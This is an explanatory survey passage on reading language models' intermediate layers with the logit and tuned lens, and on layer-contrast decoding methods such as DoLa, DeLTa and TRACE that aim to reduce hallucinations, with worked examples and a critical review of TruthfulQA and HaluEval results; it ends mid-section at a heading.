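# Earlier layers or late layers: two opposed assumptions about where a language model's truth signal is most reliable

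## How can an answer be read from a model before its last layer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The computation passes through a fixed sequence of layers, often several dozen, and the user normally sees only the result of the last one. The intermediate results have the same form as the final one, so researchers can turn them into predictions too. They sometimes find that a correct answer is most probable halfway through the network and a false one is most probable at the end, and sometimes the reverse.

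Several methods for reducing hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) use such readings. Some assume that the late layers sharpen a correct answer and so amplify the changes those layers make, while others assume that the late layers drift away from a better earlier state and so return to it. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) combines both kinds of correction in a single system.

### From tokens to probabilities

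A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. For each token it looks up a vector, the embedding. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $F_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ contributes, then

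$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

and the state after ten layers is the embedding plus ten contributions. "Layer 0" means $h_0$, the residual stream before any layer has acted.

In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so until it has run, the vector at a given position contains nothing about the rest of the sentence.

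After the last layer, $L$, a final normalization brings the vector to a standard scale, and the model multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies these closing steps to an intermediate state:

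$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the final state equals $h_\ell$, the state at layer $\ell$, plus everything the remaining layers add, and that the logit lens sets this remainder to zero. The logit lens needs no training. On GPT-2, the first model it was tried on, its readings converge fairly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer.

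The logit lens works less well on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a sensible continuation. Belrose and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the later layers' contributions do not average out to zero, so the network may rely on them as a constant offset, which the lens omits. Second, the directions that encode a feature drift from layer to layer, so the output matrix can decode an early state incorrectly even when the information is present.

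The resulting errors systematically favour some tokens over others. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average logit-lens distribution differed from the average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Unlike an error that lowers every token's score equally, this bias does not cancel out when two answers are compared at the same layer, so it favours whichever answer contains the preferred tokens.

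The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues keep the model frozen and fit the correction to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. This can make a computation legible much earlier. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model gets from "best" to "worst" in a familiar phrase. The relevant computation is legible from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only at layers 9 to 11 with the raw lens, which makes everything earlier look like noise.

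However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, right or wrong. If the model ends on a false answer, a good tuned lens should predict that false answer from an early layer's state. The tuned lens therefore makes early layers easier to read but biases the reading towards the last layer, which is a problem when testing whether the last layer is wrong. Ranade uses the raw lens, which avoids this bias but keeps all the distortions described above.

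Such a correction cannot add information that the state does not yet contain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied tuned lenses to four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, against about a third at the last layer. Later layers overturned roughly 80% of those early choices. Gupta and colleagues explain that attention has gathered too little context in the early layers, so corpus frequency is the best available guide.

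The newer Jacobian lens reads a state by using derivatives to estimate the state's average effect on the model's present and later outputs. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the lens's approximation errors grow with distance from the output. The early layers are hard to read with this lens too.

### Scoring a whole answer

An answer usually spans several tokens, so a single next-token reading is not enough. Ranade's procedure appends each candidate answer to the question, runs the model over the combined text, and looks up the logit-lens probability of every answer token at every layer. The score of candidate $i$ at layer $\ell$ is the mean log-probability of its $m_i$ tokens:

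$$s_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i} \log p_\ell(v_{i,t})$$

Here $p_\ell(v_{i,t})$ is the probability of the candidate's $t$-th token, read from the position just before it. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. Without the division by $m_i$, a long answer would tend to lose simply because it has more tokens. The candidate trajectory is the table of every candidate's score at every layer.

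Take an invented case. The question is when a certain bridge opened, the candidates are "in 1931" and "in 1937", and the model splits each into three tokens: "in", "19", and then "31" or "37". At the last of 30 layers, "in" has probability 0.50 and "19" has 0.80, while "31" has 0.10 and "37" has 0.30. The score of "in 1931" is then (−0.693 − 0.223 − 2.303)/3 = −1.07, and that of "in 1937" is (−0.693 − 0.223 − 1.204)/3 = −0.71. With made-up scores for three earlier readings, the trajectory might look like this:

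| Layer | "in 1931" | "in 1937" | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.90 | −9.40 | "in 1931" |
| 10 | −5.10 | −5.30 | "in 1931" |
| 20 | −2.40 | −2.30 | "in 1937" |
| 30 (last) | −1.07 | −0.71 | "in 1937" |

The leading candidate also changes between layers in real trajectories. In one of Ranade's examples, from Qwen3-14B, the true candidate leads from layer 0 through layer 39, and the false answer "21 years old" takes the lead only at the final layer.

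### MC1, MC2 and the two benchmarks

Two multiple-choice scores summarise how well such rankings match the truth. MC1 is the share of questions on which a true candidate ranks first. MC2 is the share of probability that the true candidates receive together, which *TruthFlow* (2025) gives as

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_j p^{\text{true}}_j}{\sum_j p^{\text{true}}_j + \sum_k p^{\text{false}}_k}$$

averaged over questions. If the bridge opened in 1937, the last row of the table earns full marks on MC1. The MC2 value depends on what goes in as $p$. With the probabilities of the whole answers (0.12 and 0.04), it is 0.75. Ranade instead applies softmax to the per-token means, which gives 0.59. His MC2 figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of papers that use whole-answer probabilities, and with candidates of unequal length the MC1 ranking can change as well.

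The scores come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions written to draw out popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Each question has true and false reference answers, and the model scores each answer separately. In the MC1 version, each question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones.

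Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the benchmark's questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. The benchmark therefore has many questions on which a model's final output is wrong, so a method that doesn't rely only on the last layer probably has more to gain there than on ordinary questions.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later piece by the benchmark's creators, recommends a version with two options per question. The concern is that a model that sees all the options at once can pick the odd one out, because several false answers paraphrase each other. Scoring each candidate separately, as Ranade does, mostly avoids this problem.

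*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) pairs one true answer with one false one. To produce the false answer, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write two plausible but wrong answers to each question and then select the more convincing one. For a question about the party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". A second set pairs true and false summaries of news articles in the same way. Li and colleagues originally showed models one answer at a time and asked whether it contained a hallucination. Ranade turned each pair into a choice between two candidates, using 500 items from the question set and 500 from the summaries, so guessing scores 50% on MC1.

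In both benchmarks, the wording of the answers reveals a lot about whether they are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, without showing it the question. On HaluEval's question set it reached an AUC of 0.973. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one; random guessing gets 0.5.) False answers in that set average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for true ones. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA the AUC was 0.715, still well above chance. A method can therefore score well on these benchmarks without using the question, which becomes important when layer 0 is considered.

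### Two opposed assumptions

Late-layer amplification is the assumption that late layers sharpen a correct hypothesis, and the name also covers the operators built on it. In the bridge example, "in 1937" gains 4.59 between layer 10 and layer 30, while "in 1931" gains 4.03. Under this assumption, the faster rise is evidence that 1937 is the right year, so its lead should be widened. An operator of this kind can also promote a candidate that finishes second but was rising faster, so it doesn't simply follow the final ranking. Layer-contrast decoding applies the idea word by word, choosing tokens by how much their probability rises from an earlier layer to the last. TRACE's version, signed mixing, combines the final scores with a summary of several layers, which is assumed to give a sharper reading of a hypothesis already visible at the last layer.

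Earliest-state recovery assumes that the final layer has drifted from a more reliable earlier state. On this view, the late rise of "in 1937" is the error, and the table's scores imply that the bridge opened in 1931. Because a summary that relies on late layers would reproduce the drift, an operator built on this assumption discards the last row and returns the layer-0 scores, −8.90 against −9.40. Both scores are very low (−8.90 corresponds to a typical token probability of about one in 7,000), but the answer depends only on their order. As a safeguard, TRACE goes back to layer 0 only if the best final score is below −1, a typical token probability of about 0.37. The final score for "in 1937" is −0.71, which is above that threshold, so TRACE would keep the final answer here.

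### Which signal, and how early?

"Truth signal" can refer to different measurements, so the evidence about these assumptions is of several kinds. The table above contains output-head readings, also called logit-lens readings, which are the predictions that the model's own final normalization and output matrix would give at each layer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures the truth signal as the logit-lens score of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one.

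The same study also trains a probe at every layer, a small classifier that predicts from the internal state alone whether the answer is correct. A probe can succeed at a layer where the logit lens ranks a wrong candidate first, because the information may lie in directions that barely affect the output matrix's scores. That would show that errors can be detected, but not that answers taken from that layer are better, as earliest-state recovery requires.

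Neither measurement shows what causes the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the output changes. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens. They removed the directions that most influenced its readings from the model's internal states and saw disproportionate effects on the model's output. That is decent evidence that the tuned lens picks up features the model uses. The evidence for the raw logit lens is weaker, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes it as correlational. On that account, its decoded tokens represent at most information that someone could recover from the state, whether or not the model uses it.

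"Earlier state" is also ambiguous, and its two meanings differ more. In *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), the earlier state is a middle layer, such as GPT-J after 16 layers. By then attention has run 16 times, and the vector at the last position can draw on the whole prompt. Early exit means taking the prediction from such a layer and ignoring the later ones.

No attention has been applied at layer 0, so at the position where the model must choose between "31" and "37", the state is only the embedding of "19". The layer-0 scores for "31" and "37" would be the same if the question had been about another bridge or the publication of a novel. Across a whole answer, the layer-0 score depends only on the last token of the prompt and the candidate's wording. Ranade leaves layer 0 out of other parts of TRACE because the logit lens there reads the input token rather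 than evidence about the candidates.

Evidence that a middle layer does better than the last one is therefore not evidence that layer 0 does too. In the invented table, early exit at layer 20 returns 1937, but going back to layer 0 returns 1931.

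## How do decoding methods amplify the late layers, and do their gains last?

Most methods that amplify the late layers build on *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, which subtracts an early layer's prediction from the final one. In the paper's first example, about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it is a plausible word at that point in the sentence. The probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the higher layers. The subtraction therefore removes most of Seattle's advantage and keeps Olympia's gain.

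The subtraction comes from contrastive decoding, an older method that subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. DoLa replaces the small model with an early layer of the large one and slows generation by only 1 to 8%.

### How DoLa picks a token

For each new token, DoLa reads a next-token distribution at the last layer, $q_N$, and applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers, $\mathcal{J}$. It then picks the early layer whose distribution differs most from the last one:

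$$M = \arg\max_{j\in\mathcal{J}} \text{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit, its maximum, when they have no token in common. Chuang and colleagues reason that if the prediction changes a lot after layer $M$, the later layers have probably added knowledge that layer $M$ lacked.

Next, a plausibility cut-off removes every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. DoLa scores each remaining token $x$ by the log ratio of its final to its early probability,

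$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

and applies softmax to the scores. Because softmax undoes the logarithm, a token's new probability is simply its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios.

Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.3, and the chosen early layer gives them 0.4 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding favours Seattle. The ratios of last-layer to early-layer probability are 1.25 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia, so if no other token passes the cut-off, DoLa gives Olympia a probability of 6/7.25, or 83%. The cut-off matters because tiny probabilities can produce very large ratios. A word fragment that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and would rank above both cities, but DoLa excludes it because 0.01 is below the cut-off of 0.05.

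The same numbers lead DoLa to a false answer if the question is instead what happens when you smash a mirror. The probability of "nothing" rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and that of "seven", the start of "seven years of bad luck", rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding would give the true answer, "nothing", but DoLa replaces it with the superstition, again at 83%.

DoLa's formula does not depend on which token is true, so it helps only if true answers rise late more often, or more steeply, than false ones. It is not obvious that they should. A model has to recall popular misconceptions from its training data just as it does facts, so both may appear in the same layers. Huang (2026) similarly writes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, that growth across depth can reflect a fact, an instruction or "an increasingly confident mistake".

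Chuang and colleagues checked part of the assumption. When LLaMA-7B names the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" are still changing in the last few layers, while those for words like "was" and "the" settle about halfway through. On a larger set of sentences, the layer whose predictions differed most from the last layer's was layer 0 for about 75% of ordinary tokens but only 36% of tokens in names. For names, it was usually layer 20 or later, out of 32. This is reasonable evidence that predictions of names settle late, but it doesn't show whether true names gain more from the late layers than false ones.

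### What the original tests found

The original tests of DoLa used four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. With DoLa, the share of answers that were both rose by 12 to 17 percentage points across the four sizes, including from 26.9% to 40.8% for the smallest model. In one case, the second-largest model originally said the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2.

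Part of this gain came from fewer empty answers. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, and LLaMA-33B gave such answers to 38% of questions. DoLa cut this to 8%. The share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the combined score rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. For the other three sizes, truthfulness rose as well.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. On FACTOR, where a model must pick the one factual continuation of a passage from four options, they ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, they ranged from 1 to 4 points.

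The best early layers for DoLa's contrast depended on the benchmark. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used validation questions to decide which range DoLa could choose from. The highest range worked best on TruthfulQA at all four model sizes, and the lowest worked best on FACTOR. They argue that TruthfulQA's short answers consist mostly of the words that carry the fact, and that the model's predictions for these words are still changing in the upper layers. FACTOR's long sentences, they say, contain many ordinary words, for which a low layer is a better contrast.

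DoLa needs labelled examples from the task to find a good setting, and the best layer can vary even between samples of the same task. When Chuang and colleagues used a single fixed layer for a whole set of arithmetic problems, layer 10 worked best on one random sample and layer 2 on another. Choosing layers at random lowered FACTOR scores for the three larger models, in one case from 61.1% to 53.8%. DoLa itself lowered the score of the much smaller GPT-2 Medium on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

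### A length bias in the multiple-choice scores

DoLa's multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA look stronger than they are. MC2 rose from 40.6 to 63.8 for LLaMA-7B and by 13 to 22 points for the larger models. MC1 rose from 25.6 to 32.2 for LLaMA-7B but changed by no more than about a point for the larger models. In those models, DoLa moved a lot of probability towards true answers without ranking a true answer first much more often.

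Some of this comes from how the test was scored. For this test only, Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax because results were better without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 is 52.2 instead of 63.8.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) showed that omitting the softmax gave long answers an advantage. The token scores were all positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total. On several questions the longest answer was also the right one. To test how much this could contribute, they took the ordinary final-layer scores, shifted them to be all positive, added 20 to each and used no early layer. LLaMA-7B then reached 31.8 on MC1 and 61.5 on MC2, almost the same as DoLa without the softmax in their replication (31.6 and 61.8). A bonus for length is therefore enough to reproduce the published gains on this model. Dividing each total by the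 number of tokens, as Ranade does in TRACE, would cancel a constant per-token bonus.

Some of the gain remains after the correction. With the softmax restored, DoLa still raised LLaMA-7B from 25.7 to 31.8 on MC1 and from 40.6 to 52.0 on MC2. However, the MC1 gain appeared only when Da Silva and colleagues switched off the plausibility cut-off. At the usual setting of a tenth, MC1 was 25.5, slightly below ordinary decoding. This is probably because a multiple-choice test fixes the wording of each candidate, so a single token that misses the cut-off can keep a true answer from being chosen.

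Chuang and colleagues also tried contrasting the last layer with layer 0 alone. LLaMA-7B scored 31.6 on MC1 and 61.7 on MC2, close to the full method's 32.2 and 63.8, and results for the larger models were similar. Layer 0 contains nothing about the question beyond the current token, so most of the published gain didn't require an early layer with a partly formed answer. The length bias probably inflates these numbers too. This version of DoLa subtracts the same layer-0 scores that TRACE's earliest-state recovery returns as the answer.

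### Later variations on the recipe

Later methods mostly keep DoLa's assumption but use it differently. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* that layer-contrast methods often treat the final layer as the most reliable. Their own method extrapolates the probabilities of important tokens past the last layer, then contrasts the result with a lower layer chosen by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

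DeLTa, by He, Takase and colleagues (2025), also extrapolates. For each token it fits a straight line through the logits from a middle layer to the last, then reads the line at a "virtual" layer $L$ beyond the end of the network:

$$\widehat{\text{logit}}^{(L)} = \hat\beta_0 + \hat\beta_1 L$$

DeLTa extends the straight-line trend in each token's logits to a virtual layer beyond the last. If one token's logit is 12.6 at layers 30, 31 and 32, and another's rises from 10.5 to 11.5 to 12.5, the first narrowly leads at layer 32, but the second wins at virtual layer 33 with 13.5. Unlike DoLa, DeLTa considers how high a token's logit already is as well as how fast it is rising, so a small late rise cannot easily overturn a large lead. The straight-line assumption works best near the top of the network. For Llama-3.1-8B, the line explains about 90% of the variation there and much less in lower layers.

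He and colleagues also tested the plausibility cut-off by itself, without extrapolation, a useful control that many papers on this subject lack. On two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the cut-off alone matched or slightly beat DeLTa for all three models tested. The cut-off never removes the most probable token, so it cannot affect greedy decoding, which always takes that token. The baseline therefore presumably sampled tokens at random, and the gain on trivia came from excluding unlikely ones. On StrategyQA, DeLTa scored 3 to 6 points higher than the cut-off alone, which is better evidence that the trend across layers contains useful information.

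SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) makes a gentler correction. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), it compares the final logits with those of earlier layers to find knowledge that the final output under-expresses, then adjusts the final logits with an approximate gradient step. One setting limits the comparison to the top few tokens. Another, the evolution rate, controls the size of the step, and a small step keeps the output close to the model's usual one. *SLED* (Zhang, 2024) reports improvements of up to 20% over existing decoding methods.

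ActLCD addresses a different weakness of DoLa, that it contrasts layers at every token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* that this disturbs easy tokens. In one arithmetic problem, the model only needed to restate the question first, but DoLa made it start calculating immediately. An early mistake like this affects everything the model writes afterwards.

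ActLCD therefore trains a small network to switch the contrast on or off for each token. Zhang and colleagues labelled the tokens in example texts by whether they needed the contrast. The network learns to imitate these labels, then refines its choices by reinforcement learning. It receives 1 point for applying a useful contrast and 2 for correctly leaving it off, and loses 1 for applying a needless contrast and 5 for omitting a useful one. On TruthfulQA, ActLCD raised the combined score of all five general-purpose models tested by 1.3 to 19.8 points.

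Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler switch that contrasted layers only when the model's confidence passed a threshold. On StrategyQA, four of the five models did worse with it than with greedy decoding at every threshold. Whether amplifying a late rise helps apparently depends on more than the model's confidence. The success of the learned switch also weakens the general assumption behind DoLa, since much of the switch's benefit comes from selecting when not to amplify the late layers.

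### Does choosing the early layer differently help?

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, kept DoLa's log ratio but chose the early layer using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. They tried three rules for choosing it: the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the last layer's, the layer with the most widely spread attention, or the layer with the most concentrated attention.

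The third rule produced the largest improvement. On LLaMA-7B, it raised MC2 from 40.4 with ordinary decoding to 62.8. DoLa reached only 56.5 on MC2 but scored slightly higher on MC1. The choice of rule mattered much less on other models. On Mistral-7B, DoLa and all three new rules gave an MC2 of 56.3 or 56.4.

Sakai and colleagues also found that DoLa's choice of layer is less dynamic than its description suggests. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, DoLa picked layer 16, the lowest layer it was allowed to use, more than 80% of the time. Earlier layers' distributions usually differ more from the final layer's, so the divergence rule mostly selects the lowest layer in the range chosen using the validation questions.

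The best layer range also differs between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lower half did best in validation for TruthfulQA and the upper half for FACTOR, the reverse of Chuang and colleagues' result. For Gemma-7B, the upper half did best for both. The original explanation, that short factual answers need a high layer and long sentences need a low one, therefore seems to hold for the first LLaMA models but not for language models in general.

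All of these tests were multiple-choice, and Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's evaluation protocol. If they also left out the softmax, the length bias affects their results too. This bias could explain why they report that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's MC1 from 30.8 to 35.1, while Da Silva and colleagues, who restored the softmax, found no change on the same model.

### What happened on other models

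Da Silva and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on ten models from seven families. They tried several layer ranges and cut-offs for each model and reported the settings with the best MC1, which, if anything, favors DoLa. On TruthfulQA, only the original LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B gained clearly. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B stayed within about a point of their baselines on both MC1 and MC2. Qwen 2 72B, the strongest model without DoLa, fell from 44 to 39 on MC1 and from 63 to 46 on MC2. On FACTOR, Pythia lost about three points, and only LLaMA-7B gained more than about one.

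They attribute this to true and false answers emerging together. They tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers and found that both stayed low, then rose sharply from the same layer. An early layer therefore provides little useful contrast. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 in the final layer, and 0.0001 and 0.00004 in the early layer. The ratios of final to early probability are 5,000 and 7,500, so the second token ranks higher, but only because of a tiny difference between two early probabilities that were both practically zero.

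This undermines the idea that facts emerge gradually, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Da Silva and colleagues describe the same pattern in LLaMA-7B and Pythia, the two models that DoLa helped. They looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training and found none. In OLMo, whose developers published intermediate checkpoints, the sudden late rise was already present after 100 billion training tokens, a small part of the total.

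Results on open-ended tests are more mixed. In tests by He et al., DoLa lowered Mistral-7B's combined truthful-and-informative score from 53.8% to 42.9%, whether it used lower or upper layers. The cut-off alone lowered the score to 40.9%, so the contrast may not have caused the loss. DeLTa scored 47.0%, also below the baseline. DoLa lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 1 point with lower layers and 9 with upper ones, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's by 4 to 5 points with either.

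In the ActLCD tests, GLM-4-9B's score fell from 56.1% to 48.4% with DoLa and to 41.9% with SLED. But DoLa raised the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of Mistral-7B trained further to follow requests by 13 to 14 points. As with LLaMA-33B, more informative answers account for most of the improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, truthfulness rose by 5 points and informativeness by 21. SLED barely changed these three models' scores. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, DoLa reduced accuracy for four of the five models.

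Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Without any correction, Llama-3.1-8B scores 44.0% in He and colleagues' paper and 28.0% in Zhang and colleagues', a larger gap than any gain either paper reports for DoLa. Differences in prompts, judges and decoding settings can evidently affect a score more than the method being tested.

### A controlled test on instruction-tuned models

The study that takes this problem most seriously is Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, which the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks (ICANN 2026) accepted. Sun used six controls:

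- training any learned method on data separate from the test questions
- scoring answers with more than one judge model and several judge prompts
- comparing each method with free adjustments, such as a lower sampling temperature
- repeating comparisons on answers of similar length and on answers that were not refusals
- computing confidence intervals by resampling the questions
- repeating the evaluation with three random seeds to measure noise

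The judges turned out to matter a great deal. The same answers from greedy decoding scored 59%, 83% or 70% depending on the judge and its prompt. One of the methods, a trained adapter, appeared to gain 1 point with the first of these judges and lose 21 with the last. (Sun calls the adapter TRACE-LD, but it has nothing to do with Ranade's TRACE.)

Sun tried DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in seven configurations, with early, middle or late layers, every fourth layer, or a single fixed layer. All seven scored between 58% and 60% on TruthfulQA, compared with about 61% for greedy decoding.

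Sun had to rewrite DoLa because the official code doesn't run on Llama 3, so an implementation error could have lowered DoLa's scores. The main comparison of methods used only 100 questions, and Sun estimates that even 200 can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The results are therefore compatible with a small loss, no effect or a small gain, but are much harder to reconcile with a gain of 12 points or more, such as Chuang and colleagues found.

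### Did the gains depend on low starting scores?

One could reply that Chuang and colleagues never claimed DoLa would improve models like this one. They tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, and those models had low starting scores. Sun accepts this and doesn't dispute their results. Sun suggests that instruction tuning may already provide most of the improvement that adjusting token probabilities can achieve.

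The combined truthful-and-informative scores from the four papers give this reply some support. The table sorts them by starting score and gives a range where a paper tested several layer settings.

| Model | Tested by | Ordinary decoding | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Chuang and colleagues | 26.9 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 28.0 | 40.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Zhang and colleagues | 28.1 | 41.8 |
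| Mistral-7B v0.3, instruction-tuned | Zhang and colleagues | 37.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, chat version | Zhang and colleagues | 42.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues | 44.0 | 48.2–48.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | He and colleagues | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, chat version | Zhang and colleagues | 56.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | Sun | about 61 | 58–60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | He and colleagues | 64.1 | 55.0–62.9 |

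Every model that started below 45% gained, and every model that started above 50% lost. Whether a model was base or instruction-tuned predicts the outcome less well, since three tuned models gained and two base models lost. Ten comparisons with different judges are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the reply if it is changed to refer to "low-scoring" models instead of "base" models.

It is less clear why low-scoring models gain. Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain why high-scoring models lose, because asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its score from 61% to 73% in Sun's tests. A more likely factor is that several of the low scores reflect uninformative answers. The three models that gained most in Zhang and colleagues' tests initially gave informative answers only 52 to 67% of the time, and DoLa raised that figure by 13 to 21 points. LLaMA-7B is an exception,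 because 96% of its answers were already informative and DoLa still made them more truthful.

On multiple-choice tests, where a model can't give an empty answer, a low starting score does not guarantee that DoLa will help. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, DoLa raised the original LLaMA-7B's MC1 score from about 25 to 32, but OLMo-7B, a base model that started at 25, stayed there.

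## When does the right answer appear only in the last layers?

Amplifying the late layers makes the most sense if the right answer appears only there. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, argues that language models usually recall facts this way. In the pattern Gao calls late crystallization, the right answer is absent from the top predictions at every intermediate layer, then appears abruptly at the end.

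The evidence comes mainly from TruthfulQA's 817 questions. At each layer, Gao used the logit lens to rank the whole vocabulary and looked up the first token of the right answer, $a$. The "factual emergence point" is the earliest layer at which this token ranks in the top 10:

$$L_{\text{FEP}} = \min\{\ell : \text{rank}_\ell(a) \le 10\}$$

If the token never enters the top 10 at an intermediate layer, Gao sets the emergence point to the final layer. For Qwen2.5-7B this applied to 702 questions (85.9%). The table gives this "late share" for five models, along with their late share on a control task, judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

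| Model | Late share, TruthfulQA | Late share, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 71% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | about 27% | 2.0% |

The larger Qwen2.5-14B had a late share of 77.7% on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-7B had a late share of 98.2% on 1,200 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Gao concludes from the low film-review figures for Qwen and Mistral that late emergence is specific to factual recall.

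### Late, or never?

Under this definition, a token that ranks 4,000th at layer 27 and first at layer 28 gets an emergence point of 28. So does a token that ranks 4,000th at every layer. Only the first is a fact that crystallized late, but Gao's breakdown by layer puts both in one row. The 85.9% is therefore an upper limit on the share of such facts.

Gao's own results suggest that the second case is common. Pythia and Gemma have a late share of 100% on the film reviews because, as Gao says, they can't do the task without examples. Gao therefore leaves them out of the comparison, but their results show that a model that never finds the right answer gets the highest possible late share.

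The models tested on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version didn't find many answers there either. Their MC1 scores before any correction were 19% to 22%. With four or five options per question, only one of them right, random guessing would score about 20% to 25%. (MC1 compares whole answers, so it doesn't tell us exactly how often the right first token reaches the top 10 at the last layer. But it does rule out the idea that the last layer usually ranks the true answer first.)

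Gao also varied the cut-off. With a top 100 instead of a top 10, the late share was still 64.7%, which Gao counts as a sign of robustness. With a top 1 it was 100%, so the right token never ranked first at an intermediate layer on any of the 817 questions. If the last layer ranked it first on many questions, layer 27 would probably do so on at least a few.

The first token is also a poor stand-in for the answer. In Hugging Face's copy of the benchmark, *truthful qa*, one question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The best answer, that they pass through your digestive system, begins with "The". Other accepted answers begin with "Nothing" or "You", but false answers can also begin with "You", such as "You grow watermelons in your stomach". Whether "The" or "You" is in the top 10 therefore reveals little about the model's knowledge of digestion.

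This may also explain a pattern that Gao calls the computability–memorization spectrum. Questions about logical falsehoods had an average emergence point of 22.1 out of 28 layers, while those about history and psychology averaged 28.0 with no variation. Gao interprets this to mean that models can compute answers to the logical questions but must recall answers to the others. However, the answers to many of the logical questions begin with "Yes" or "No", which are likely continuations of almost any yes-or-no question. A category in which the token never appears would also get exactly 28.0 with no variation.

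### Two checks that settle less than they seem to

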